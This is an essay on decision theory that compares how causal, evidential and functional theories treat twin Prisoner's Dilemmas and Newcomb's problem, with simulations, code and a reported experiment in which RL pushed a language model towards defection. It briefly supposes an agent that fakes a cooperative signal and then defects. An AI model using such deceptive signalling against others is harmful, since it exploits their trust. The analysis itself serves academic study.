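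Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated the competition using a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 7 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the lone cooperator gets 1. The population has three types of agent: those that always cooperate, those that always defect (which Topper uses to represent CDT), and those that follow FDT. Before playing, each agent receives a signal about the other's type, which is right 90% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other two types with equal probability.

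CDT agents defect against everybody, so they ignore the signal. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent, because cooperating then has an expected value of 6.16 and defecting 4.30. They defect when it indicates either of the other types. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal are certain to act alike. If the three types start out equally common, the average payoffs in the first generation are 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for agents who always cooperate.

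The main simulation had 10,000 agents and ran for 750 generations. In each generation Topper paired the agents at random 100 times. He then copied 1% of them, favouring those with high winnings, removed 1%, favouring those with low winnings, and reassigned 0.1% to a random type. He also varied the conditions:

- **Signal accuracy.** At 60% or below, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile. They behaved exactly like CDT agents and spread at the same rate. At about 65%, FDT eventually came to dominate.
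- **Payoffs.** Topper drew new payoffs at random six times, keeping the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reports that FDT did very well across these runs.
- **Starting numbers.** When CDT agents began with a large majority, FDT agents still took over in the end. Without random reassignment they did not, and CDT agents kept a lead of roughly nine to one.

Topper concludes that FDT can invade a population of CDT agents but not the other way round. However, FDT agents began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size, and random reassignment pushes the groups towards equal size whether or not either has an advantage. So FDT outcompetes CDT once it is common, but its rise from a small minority depends on the assumption of random reassignment.

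The model favours agents who can recognise their own kind and cooperate with them, while agents who cooperate with everyone do worst of all. No agent in the model can send the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent and then defect. The altered agent from the LessWrong discussion would do exactly that, and it would do well until others learned to detect it.

### Training a language model in twin games

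A 2026 experiment applied a different kind of selection, which pushed towards defection. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the experimenters trained the language model Kimi K2.6 further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well. They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market stalls could hold their prices or slash them. Others hid the choice in a trivial task, such as naming a colour, where a warm colour counted as cooperating and a cool one as defecting. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi reliably identified the game anyway.

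At each step of training, the model gave 16 responses to each prompt. The experimenters scored each response by its average points against the other 15. In half of the prompts, each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. In the other half, a lone defector got 10 instead of 2. Training lasted 70 steps, by which time the model's behaviour had settled.

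This procedure rewards defection even though defection makes the whole group worse off. Let p be the proportion of responses that cooperate, and ignore the small correction needed because no response plays against itself. Then:

Score of a cooperator = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Score of a defector = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Mean score of the group = p × (2p − 1) + (1 − p) × 2p = p

| Cooperation rate | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group's mean |
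|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The training reinforces each response according to how far its score is above or below the group's mean. If p is the fraction of the group that cooperates, a defector scores p above the mean and a cooperator scores 1 − p below it. Each round of training therefore makes defection more common, which lowers the mean. If 90% of the group cooperates at first, the average score falls from 0.9 points toward 0.

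This can happen only because responses from the same model sometimes differ. Language models normally choose words with some randomness, so two instances with the same prompt have the same *probability* of cooperating but don't necessarily make the same choice. If all 16 responses cooperated, none would score above the mean and training would change nothing. Exact copies in the twin game always make the same choice, so neither can score above the mean by defecting alone. The experiment therefore selects for success in outcomes that cannot occur in the twin game.

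The effects spread beyond the training games. The experimenters asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training. On 24 of 130 questions from DTBench, a set of test questions about decision theory, Kimi's answer changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports. On 2 it changed the other way. Only 3 of the 24 involved a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved a predictor. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

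Some of the change was shallow. When the experimenters asked instead whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, the trained model's answer was still no all 20 times. Its reasoning seemed to lead it to the view of most LessWrong users that cooperation is rational.

The experimenters designed the games to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think companies are very unlikely to train their models on anything so close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. In more ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, and other training might easily cancel it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice. The result also isn't evidence that CDT is correct, since the same training would reinforce defection whichever theory were true.

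CDT may not be the only theory that recommends defecting here. The experimenters show that EDT's advice depends on what the model believes about its own habits. If it is certain that it either always cooperates or always defects, its choice reveals what the other instance will do, and EDT recommends cooperating. If it knows exactly how often it cooperates, one more choice gives it no new evidence, and EDT recommends defecting. EDT also recommends defecting if the model considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The model should then be two-thirds confident that the other instance cooperates if it chooses to cooperate itself, and one-third confident if it chooses to defect. With the smaller temptation, cooperating is worth a third of a point and defecting two-thirds.

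One reader of the post, who generally prefers theories like FDT, thought that such theories should probably recommend defection here too. Whether they do depends largely on what the two instances have in common. Suppose an FDT agent chooses one probability of cooperating, p, for both instances, and each then makes its own random draw. When a lone defector gets 2 points, the expected score is p, so the agent should always cooperate. When a lone defector gets 10, the expected score is 9p − 8p², which peaks at about 2.5 points when p is 9/16, compared with 1 point for always cooperating. So in the half of the prompts with the 10-point payoff, the agent would want both instances to defect about 44% of the time.

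An FDT agent might also choose later, after writing out reasoning that the other instance doesn't share. By then, the two instances may be computing similar functions instead of the same one. According to *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, this kind of difference is enough to undermine cooperation on one reading of FDT. On that reading, each agent imagines changing the output of its own algorithm and asks what would follow, much as a causal agent does with her act. If the other player's algorithm is only similar, changing one output needn't change the other.

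## What changes if the agent chooses a mathematical object instead of an action?

A causal agent in the twin game imagines setting her own act while her twin's stays unchanged. In the proposed solution, she instead imagines setting the value that their shared function returns in this situation, which both acts depend on. Both players then cooperate if she sets it to "cooperate" and defect if she sets it to "defect". To formalize this, we need a causal graph that contains the value.

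### Adding the function's output to the graph

The graph for the twin game already has a common cause, the event that put the same program into both rooms. Suppose the agent knows all about that event, because she has read the whole program and checked that the machine in the other room runs the same lines. She still has to work out what the program returns, and when she does, she will learn both acts at once. But by the usual rules for causal graphs, two effects of a common cause become independent once we know everything about the cause, so learning her own act should tell her nothing new about her twin's.

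Yudkowsky makes the point with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose you have checked that both work, and a reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. You might pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, and the same for one that returns $10 if the calculator on Neptune shows 669168. If the two displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance of both results, and a bet that paid $100 on the combination would be worth $25. But you wouldn't pay even ten cents for that bet, because two working calculators will show the same answer to the same multiplication.

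His solution is to add a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. This node is separate from the factory that made the calculators, and we can learn its value only from something that depends on it, such as a display or a sum on paper. The node also lets us reason sensibly about faulty machines. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a blog post that summarises his theory, Yudkowsky imagines three calculators working out 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and the third shows 56,086, we treat the displays as noisy readings of the same quantity and conclude that the third is faulty.

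When Yudkowsky draws an arrow from a multiplication to a calculator on Neptune, he claims only that our uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules as our uncertainty about a hidden cause. He denies that arithmetic physically acts on the calculator.

### Setting the output

In the twin game, the new node goes between the two acts:

Agent's act ← Output of shared function → Twin's act

This is the same shape as the graph with the copying event in the middle. What differs is where the agent intervenes. The probability of any combination of values is

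P(output) × P(agent's act | output) × P(twin's act | output)

Setting the function's output deletes the first factor, which is the probability that the function returns "cooperate", and leaves both arrows in place. The agent's earlier 30% credence that her twin would cooperate was this probability, so it no longer affects the value of either choice. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000.

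The dominance argument also fails on this graph, because it applies only to states that the agent's choice cannot affect, and the twin's act is now downstream of the choice variable.

The players needn't be perfectly reliable. Suppose each machine has an independent 1% chance of pressing the wrong button. An agent gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, plus $1,000 if she defects. If the function returns "cooperate", she can expect 99% of the million and 1% of the thousand, or $990,010. If it returns "defect", she can expect 1% of the million and 99% of the thousand, or $10,990.

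EDT also recommends cooperating in the twin game, so seeing what an agent gains by setting a function's output instead of conditioning on her act requires a different case, such as the smoking lesion. Setting the function's output to "smoke" leaves the chance of a lesion at one half, because the lesion isn't downstream of the function. Smoking is therefore worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000, just as under CDT. Neal explains that the two approaches agree because choosing a function's output is equivalent to choosing an act when only one instance of the function is relevant. Other people may run the same function, but whether they smoke doesn't affect the agent's health.

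The lesion must influence the agent's choice somehow, or it wouldn't correlate with smoking. In Yudkowsky's similar case about chewing gum, the gene affects which computation a person runs, but not what any given computation returns. An agent who supposes that her own computation returned "don't chew" therefore has no reason to think she lacks the gene. She should think that everyone who runs that computation would give up gum and get more abscesses, because gum protects against them in his version.

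So an agent who reasons this way must distinguish correlations that run through a shared function from all the others. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But the two machines' answers to the same sum are linked, because both depend on what the sum comes to. Yudkowsky and Soares call this logical dependence "subjunctive dependence" and count ordinary causal dependence as a special case of it. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever the calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different.

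### Timeless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) was the first of three related theories to use this idea. Its rule is to choose as if setting the output of the abstract computation one implements, wherever that computation runs. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives a formula, which in the notation used here is:

TDT: choose the a that maximises Σ P(this computation returns a □→ o | everything else the agent knows) × u(o)

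The sum runs over possible outcomes o. The symbol □→ means "if the first statement were true, the second would be true". To evaluate such a conditional, the agent sets the output node to a and follows the graph's arrows to every instance of the computation.

Before doing so, she accounts for everything she knows about the computation's starting state. Her genes, her upbringing and the copying event helped determine which computation she runs. Once she knows which one it is, she can learn nothing more about them from its output. Yudkowsky can therefore justify the surgery on the grounds that a timeless agent has already taken the causes into account. CDT lacks this justification because a causal agent pretends that her act has no causes.

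The phrase "this computation" refers to the calculation that contains the formula. This self-reference doesn't cause an infinite loop, because the calculation doesn't have to run itself to find out what it returns. It only works out what would follow if it returned each possible output.

Yudkowsky also argues that CDT models choices inconsistently. He imagines a causal theorist called Bob who watches a thousand people face Newcomb's problem. Bob can tell what is in the box from each person's choice, because he treats the choice and the prediction as effects of a common cause. But when his own turn comes, he removes the causes of his choice from the graph and treats the contents of the box as independent of what he does. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case.

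A causal theorist can reply that Bob was predicting before and is now comparing the effects of his own options. Yudkowsky says that using the new graph to assign probabilities doesn't commit anyone to TDT. Bob could accept the output node, use it to predict what everyone will do, and still set only his own act when he chooses. Adding the node therefore produces cooperation only if the agent also treats it as her choice variable. Whether a causal agent is entitled to do that is a separate question.

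Setting the output affects only players who run the same computation, and other players can take advantage of this. A commenter under the 2009 post described a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Two TDT agents are already entered, and a contestant submits a third agent, whose code the others can read. Each TDT agent knows that it is equally likely to face the other TDT agent or the newcomer. If the newcomer follows CDT, a TDT agent expects 2.5 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, since the other TDT agent will make the same choice it does. It therefore cooperates, and the newcomer defects and gets 6 points, whereas a newcomer that followed TDT would get only 5.

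So even a contestant who follows TDT should submit an agent that doesn't. Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class of problems he designed TDT for. In those problems, the payoff depends on what an agent decides, but not on the algorithm it uses to decide. But in this game, the two TDT agents respond to how the newcomer's decision is related to theirs. He also wondered whether they might do better by defecting whenever someone submitted a CDT agent, to discourage this, but he considered it an open problem.

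### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) replaces the causal graph with a program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a program P that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in many places. If S returns Y on input X, every part of P that calls S on X receives Y.

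Dai calls these the "computational consequences" of the choice. There are also "logical consequences", which arise when a program calls a different subroutine that always returns the same output as S. These cover the case of two calculators of different design. The rule is:

UDT: on input X, return the Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

E is a possible history of how the world's programs run, U(E) is its utility, and P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y on X. In the twin game, the world program calls S twice with the same input, so both calls return Y. The agent gets $1,000,000 if Y is "cooperate" and $1,000 if Y is "defect".

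The probabilities in the formula come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", but the formula doesn't specify how to calculate them. Dai says that how to reason under mathematical uncertainty is an open problem.

UDT differs from TDT in how it treats evidence. A UDT agent never updates her probabilities on the input X, and uses X only to find the places in the world program where her output matters. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks her for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads.

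Suppose the coin lands heads and the predictor is perfect. An agent who updates on heads compares having nothing with keeping $100, so she refuses. Dai's agent still counts both possible results of the toss. If her function returns "pay" on heads, she has nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. If it returns "refuse", she has $100 either way, so she pays. Paying can be worthwhile even if the predictor is not very good, because it costs $50 on average and only has to raise the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on Yudkowsky's theory, TDT gives the wrong answer here because it updates on the coin before calculating expected utility.

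The first version of UDT chose an output for one input at a time, which can cause problems when two instances receive different inputs. Suppose one player is in a red room and the other in a blue room, and they win only if they choose differently. An agent who considers only what to return in the red room has to guess what her function returns in the blue one. An agent who chooses the whole input-output mapping can pick one that gives a different answer for each colour. In February 2010, Dai published a follow-up that presents explicit optimisation of the whole strategy as the fix for a bug in the original. Both players in the twin game have the same input, so the correction makes no difference there.

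### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares later put functional decision theory (FDT) in a form that makes it easy to compare with CDT. Let V be the agent's utility, P her beliefs, G her graph and x what she has observed. Then:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The FDT agent sets a variable for what FDT returns when it receives her beliefs, graph and observations, instead of setting her physical act. CDT conditions on her observations x, whereas FDT uses x to specify which variable she sets. If an FDT agent observes something new, she sets a different variable instead of discarding the worlds that the observation rules out.

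The second difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million if it predicts that the agent will leave the thousand when she sees both boxes full. An agent who sees the million and conditions on it takes both boxes, whether she follows CDT or EDT. An FDT agent takes only the million, because she chooses what her function returns for two full boxes, and the prediction depends on that output.

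The formula works only if the graph shows how changing a function's output would change everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares assume they have such a graph and acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to construct one in general.

FDT is meant as a general statement of the idea behind both earlier theories. According to the wiki entry on Yudkowsky's theory, FDT's creators hoped to include Dai as a co-author of the paper, but he declined because it presented FDT as a variant of CDT with logical causes, while he had intended UDT to be closer in spirit to EDT. Both interpretations lead to the same choice in the twin game. The output node has no arrows leading into it, so learning its value and setting its value have the same effect on the rest of the graph.

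### Searching over programs

The twin game becomes very simple if we write the whole situation as a program. A *policy* is a program that takes in observations and returns an act. The environment, Env, is a program that takes in a policy and returns the agent's utility. The agent tries out every available policy in Env and chooses the one with the highest result:

Best policy = the policy that maximises Env(policy)

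For a game against an exact copy, the environment calls the policy once for each player:

```
def env(policy):
    agent_act = policy()
    twin_act = policy()
    return payoff(agent_act, twin_act)
```

Suppose mutual cooperation scores 10, mutual defection −5, a lone defector 20 and a lone cooperator −20. The only available policies are one that always returns "cooperate" and one that always returns "defect". Both calls to the chosen policy return the same action, so the environment returns 10 for the cooperating policy and −5 for the defecting one, and the search selects cooperation. With the payoffs used elsewhere for the twin game, the cooperating policy scores $1,000,000 and the defecting one $1,000.

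Allowing random policies doesn't change the answer. If a policy cooperates with probability p and makes a fresh random draw for each player, its expected score is

10p² − 20p(1 − p) + 20(1 − p)p − 5(1 − p)²

The two middle terms cancel, and what remains rises steadily from −5 when p is 0 to 10 when p is 1.

CDT's intervention amounts to one extra line after the two calls, which overwrites `agent_act` but not `twin_act`:

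| | Policy returns "cooperate" | Policy returns "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's act overwritten with "cooperate"** | 10 | −20 |
| **Agent's act overwritten with "defect"** | 20 | −5 |

Defecting is better by 10 or by 15. This is the right answer if something can change one player's act while the program is running, after both players have decided. If the agent can affect the world only through what her policy returns, the extra line describes something that never happens.

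Causal theorists use the extra line only to work out what the agent's act causes, so they would keep it even if they agreed that the original code describes everything that will happen. The disagreement is therefore not about which program correctly describes the game, though this framing makes it look that way.

The original code also assumes part of what it seems to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, instead of what would happen if her own function returned something else. They conclude that this is no easier in Newcomb's problem, because she would also have to imagine the predictor predicting the new function. The programmer makes the equivalent assumption in the twin game by calling `policy` twice, so that changing the policy in one room also changes it in the other.

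### Which change produces cooperation

FDT seems to differ from CDT only in its choice variable. Both rules maximise expected utility, and both intervene on the choice variable without changing anything upstream of it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this difference using Charles Peirce's distinction between a type and a token, which is one particular occurrence of the type. A CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is a", while an FDT agent intervenes on the type.

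However, MacDermott and colleagues show that this exchange combines two changes. They use *mechanised* causal graphs, in which every ordinary variable has an extra parent that determines how it responds to its other causes. The extra parent of a decision D is the agent's *decision rule*, written D̃. In this notation, an FDT agent chooses the rule d̃ that maximises

E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

This differs from CDT because the agent sets her decision rule instead of her act, and doesn't condition on what she has observed. It also differs in what counts as causation. Suppose both players' policies are compiled from the same source code. Intervening on the agent's policy could mean changing the compiled program on her own machine, which is physical causation and leaves her twin's program unchanged. It could also mean changing how the source code compiles everywhere, which MacDermott and colleagues call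 logical causation. This puts an arrow from the agent's policy to her twin's.

An agent can make either change without the other, which gives four theories:

| | Physical causation | Logical causation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sets the act, after updating on observations** | CDT: defects | Updateful FDT: cooperates |
| **Sets the decision rule, without updating** | Updateless CDT: defects | FDT: cooperates |

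Updateful FDT, which MacDermott and colleagues believe is new, reverses the usual direction of influence between rule and act. Choosing an act logically affects the agent's rule, and through it her twin's.

In the twin game, cooperation comes entirely from the change to logical causation. The players observe nothing before they choose, so choosing a rule for responding to observations is the same as choosing an act, and ignoring observations changes nothing.

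In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, choosing a policy instead of an act is enough to change the agent's decision. The predictor bases its prediction on her policy, so even a graph that includes only physical causes has an arrow from her policy to the contents of the box. An agent who follows updateless CDT, choosing policies but recognising only physical causes, therefore takes one box and wins the million, even when the boxes are transparent. She still defects against her twin, so Lewis's argument that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem doesn't carry over to this theory.

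## Does causal decision theory cooperate if it chooses among programs?

CDT tells an agent to choose the option with the best expected causal effects, but doesn't specify what counts as an option. A less radical change than adopting TDT or one of its successors might therefore be to keep CDT's rule and let the agent in the twin game choose a program instead of an act. Her twin runs the same program, so a program that cooperates will win her $1,000,000 and one that defects will win her $1,000. She chooses a program that cooperates, and seems to have reached TDT's answer by ordinary causal reasoning.

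The idea that the agent chooses a program is especially appealing when she is a computer, since everything a computer does comes from its program. But whether her twin runs the program she chooses depends on what her choice changes. It could set the program in both rooms, or only in her own. It could also set the function that both players compute, while leaving her free to act differently. Each possibility has its own causal graph, and CDT recommends cooperation in only one of them.

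### Setting the program in both rooms

Suppose a single variable determines which program runs on both machines:

Agent's act ← Program → Twin's act

The agent sets Program. She may have thousands of programs to choose from, but both players in the twin game receive the same single input, and every deterministic program returns either "cooperate" or "defect" on it. CDT therefore has only two values to compare:

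| Program returns | Agent's act | Twin's act | Agent's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | Cooperates | Cooperates | $1,000,000 |
| "Defect" | Defects | Defects | $1,000 |

Cooperation wins by $999,000.

This graph is right for some physical arrangements. A technician who types a program into a console that loads it onto both machines is in the same position as a programmer who writes the code before it is copied. Under CDT, both should choose a program that cooperates. But the agent in the twin game is one of the players. The copying is over, and nothing she does can affect the other machine. For the graph to describe her choice, the arrow from Program to Twin's act must represent something other than a physical process that her choice sets off.

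### Setting the program in one room

Now suppose she can change only the program on her own machine. The graph has a separate variable for each program:

Agent's act ← Agent's program ← Copying → Twin's program → Twin's act

When she imagines setting her own program, the intervention cuts the arrow into it from Copying. Her twin's program stays as it was. Her options now look like this:

| | Twin's program returns "cooperate" | Twin's program returns "defect" |
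|---|---|---|
| **Agent installs a program that cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent installs a program that defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of the original game with new labels. If p is her credence that her twin's program cooperates, a cooperating program is worth $1,000,000p and a defecting one is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. So she installs a defecting program, her twin reasons the same way about his machine, and each wins $1,000. This is why the updateless version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe defects against a twin, even though it chooses a policy instead of an act.

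Adding more programs to the list doesn't make causal decision theory cooperate. Each new program adds a row that repeats one of the two above, and the theory defects because of the two cells where the players' programs differ.

Letting the agent choose an entire decision theory doesn't help either. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines an agent that starts out following CDT and may revise its own way of reasoning at 7am. It would adopt something like TDT for cases where its source code has a physical effect after 7am, but keep CDT for cases where the effect came earlier or where a correlation comes only from common ancestry. It would still defect against a copy made at 6am, because it reasons that rewriting itself won't physically affect that copy.

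A causal agent doesn't need to be confident of a physical link to cooperate, though. Suppose she thinks there is a probability s that the program she types in will load in both rooms, and that otherwise it will load only in hers. Then:

Value of a cooperating program = s × $1,000,000 + (1 − s) × p × $1,000,000

Value of a defecting program = s × $1,000 + (1 − s) × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The cooperating program is better by $1,000,000s − $1,000, whatever p is, so she should install it if s is above 0.001. But s is the probability that her choice actually loads a program onto the other machine, and knowing that the two machines are exact copies doesn't raise that probability above zero.

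### Programs that read each other

The case for choosing programs looks stronger in a different game, where each machine reads the other's source code before it acts. The list of options can then include a "clique" program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, the agent wins:

| Agent's program | Twin always cooperates | Twin always defects | Twin runs the clique program |
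|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Always defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Clique program** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The clique program weakly dominates always defecting. It does just as well against the two simple programs, and it earns $999,000 more against an opponent running the clique program. A causal agent therefore prefers it to always defecting if she thinks there is any chance that her twin has installed it too. The table has two Nash equilibria, one where both players always defect and one where both run the clique program.

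So CDT can recommend a program that cooperates with its copy, even when each player sets only her own program. This works here because the other machine reads the code she installs, so her choice has a physical effect in the other room. In the twin game, neither side can read the other's code.

Even in this game, the agent cooperates only if she has no further choice to make after the machines have read each other. Suppose she can install the clique program, wait until her twin's machine has read it, and then press a button herself. Her twin's machine responds to her program, not to the button. Pressing "defect" therefore gains her $1,000 whether he is going to cooperate or defect, so a causal agent would press it.

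### Setting the function and the act separately

The same problem arises if a causal agent can choose the output of the function that both players compute. Suppose she accepts that her twin's act depends on this output, but still treats her own act as something she can set independently. Her act is then what we can call a separate action, and she has two variables to set:

Function's output → Twin's act

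Agent's act (no arrows in)

There is no arrow from the function's output to her own act, because intervening on the act removes it. She has four possible plans:

| Function returns | Agent's act | Twin's act | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperate" | Cooperates | Cooperates | $1,000,000 |
| "Cooperate" | Defects | Cooperates | $1,001,000 |
| "Defect" | Cooperates | Defects | $0 |
| "Defect" | Defects | Defects | $1,000 |

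The best plan is to have the function return "cooperate" and then defect. It is worth $1,001,000, the payoff for defecting when the other player cooperates. The same plan is best in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting alone always has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

But her twin is a copy, so he draws the same graph and adopts the same plan. The function returns "cooperate", both players defect anyway, and each wins $1,000, a million dollars less than expected.

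Her mistake was to assume that her twin's act follows the function although her own does not. Nothing about the two players justifies treating them differently. We might therefore hope that she would cooperate once she noticed the mistake. Suppose she gives a probability r to her twin's doing what the function returns, and expects him to override it and defect otherwise. If the function returns "cooperate", her own two acts have these values:

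Value of cooperating = r × $1,000,000

Value of defecting = r × $1,001,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 = $1,000,000r + $1,000

As she realises that her twin will override the function just as she does, r falls to zero and the function's output no longer matters. Defecting is still $1,000 better, so correcting her false belief about her twin returns her to the original dilemma.

Choosing a function's output makes the agent cooperate only if her act is identical to that output, so that she can't set one without the other. CDT treats the two as separate whenever it evaluates an act by intervening on it, because the intervention lets the act differ from what the function returns.

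So for CDT to cooperate, the agent must lose the option of setting her own act; adding programs or functions to her existing options isn't enough. This is strange for a theory on which extra options are never supposed to be a disadvantage. By CDT's calculation, being able to set the act separately raises the value of the best plan from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000. But in a game between copies, players who calculate this way each win $999,000 less than players who can set only the function.

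### Why the act is separate in the first place

CDT cuts the agent's choice off from its causes because an agent that could draw conclusions from having made a choice might reason itself into a contradiction. Yudkowsky's post discusses an agent with several numbered actions, each worth its own number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7 and then considers action 6. It knows that it always picks the best action, so it concludes that if it chose action 6, action 6 would have to be worth at least 7, although it is worth only 6.

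An intervention blocks this inference, because the agent imagines action 6 happening without asking what reasoning would have led to it. CDT cuts the causal link just before the physical act. TDT cuts earlier, between the agent's reasoning and the output of that reasoning, so the act still depends on the output. Either cut prevents the contradiction. The example therefore shows that a deliberating agent has to treat something as independent of its causes, but it doesn't show that this should be the act rather than the function's output.

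### An override in Newcomb's problem

A short program for Newcomb's problem makes it clearer what a separate action would have to be:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    opaque_box = 1000000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = policy()
    choice = override()
    return opaque_box + (1000 if choice == "two boxes" else 0)
```

The predictor is perfect because it runs the agent's policy. Without the line that calls `override`, an agent wins $1,000,000 with a one-box policy and $1,000 with a two-box policy. With that line, the policy still determines what is in the opaque box, but the override determines how many boxes the agent takes. An agent who could set both would choose a one-box policy and a two-box override, and win $1,001,000.

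Something like this could physically happen. A predictor might read a robot's program, see that it takes one box, and put the million in. Just before the robot chooses, a cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory and make it take both boxes. If the predictor had no way to foresee the ray, the robot would leave with all the money. If the agent could produce such rays at will without the predictor knowing, CDT's advice to take both boxes would be excellent.

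But a cosmic ray isn't a choice. Whether the override is the agent's choice depends on what computes the value that `override` returns. If the agent's own reasoning computes it, then the override is part of the agent's program, and the line belongs inside `policy`. A predictor who runs the whole program will run the override too, and will leave the box empty. If something else computes it, the predictor may well miss it, but then the agent isn't the one who decides to take both boxes. Likewise, in the twin game, any reasoning that leads the agent to override the shared function will lead her twin to override it too.

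If the override is only a way of measuring what an act causes, as causal theorists hold, then nobody can carry out the plan worth $1,001,000. But then a causal agent doesn't need the function as an extra option, because she can already conclude that she should defect by measuring the effects of the act alone.

### A causal agent that can't recognise its copy

A LessWrong post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, tries to explain CDT's defection in purely computational terms. (ADT is a close relative of UDT.) The agent is a program, A(), that returns an act. The world is a program, U(), that calls A() and returns the agent's utility. Neither program takes any input, and the agent can read both. It looks for proofs of the form "if A() returns x, then U() returns u", and returns the x with the highest u it finds.

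The post divides this agent into three modules. A Simulator runs code for a limited number of steps to see what it returns. A Correlator compares the source code of two functions and tries to prove that they return the same thing. An Executive divides the available computing time between the other two and picks the best act. The post defines CDT as an agent that has a Simulator but no Correlator.

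Such an agent can't work out what its own copy will do, because it would have to simulate the copy's attempt to simulate it, and so on without end. A faster computer wouldn't help, since simulating the copy would take more computation too. In the simplest version, the agent replaces any function it can't finish running with an unknown, assumes some probability distribution over the unknowns, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

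To apply this to the twin game, let a be 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let b be the same for its twin. The agent's winnings are

U = $1,000,000b + $1,000(1 − a)

Without a Correlator, b is an unknown that has nothing to do with a. Changing a from 0 to 1 costs $1,000, so the agent defects. With a Correlator, it can prove that b = a. Substituting a for b gives

U = $1,000 + $999,000a

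and the agent cooperates.

A reader of the post spotted a complication. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the world program may simply call the agent's function twice. Does an agent that defects pick one of the two calls at random to count as "myself"? The post's author replied that it does not. When both calls are to the same function, even this causal agent knows that it influences both players, so it cooperates. To get CDT's usual answer, the copy has to be a second function with a different name and the same source code:

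| World program | What the causal agent does |
|---|---|
| `payoff(A(), A())` | Cooperates |
| `payoff(A(), B())`, where B has the same code as A | Defects |

This result is awkward because the two world programs return the same payoff whatever code A contains. Some compilers merge duplicate functions to save space. A compiler that did so here would turn the program in the bottom row into the one above it, and the causal agent would then cooperate instead of defecting, although the game is the same.

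A causal theorist might prefer the two names because a single name leaves out the fact that there are two machines and the agent is only one of them. This is a reasonable way to choose between the two programs, but it amounts to deciding whether the agent's choice sets the program in both rooms or only in her own. So the framework doesn't determine which graph is right, and the person who writes the world program has to decide that beforehand.

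The post's description of CDT as an agent without a Correlator also has a problem. This agent defects because it doesn't know that its copy will make the same choice. The causal agent that philosophers have in mind knows this and defects anyway. If we gave it a Correlator, it could prove that b = a, but it would still hold b fixed when it imagined changing a. The post's agent therefore behaves like a causal agent in this game, but for a different reason.

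The Correlator itself may be harder to build than the post's author hoped, which was that running code and comparing source code would be enough to find every correlation. The same reader objected that an agent might be too weak to evaluate two functions, f and g, yet need to know that f() + g() equals g() + f(). The author showed how to derive this by comparing code, but conceded that the agent would then have to compare arbitrary pieces of code, including pieces that appear nowhere in the world program. Exact copies are the easiest case because their code is identical. Two programs of different design that compute the same function could be much harder to match.

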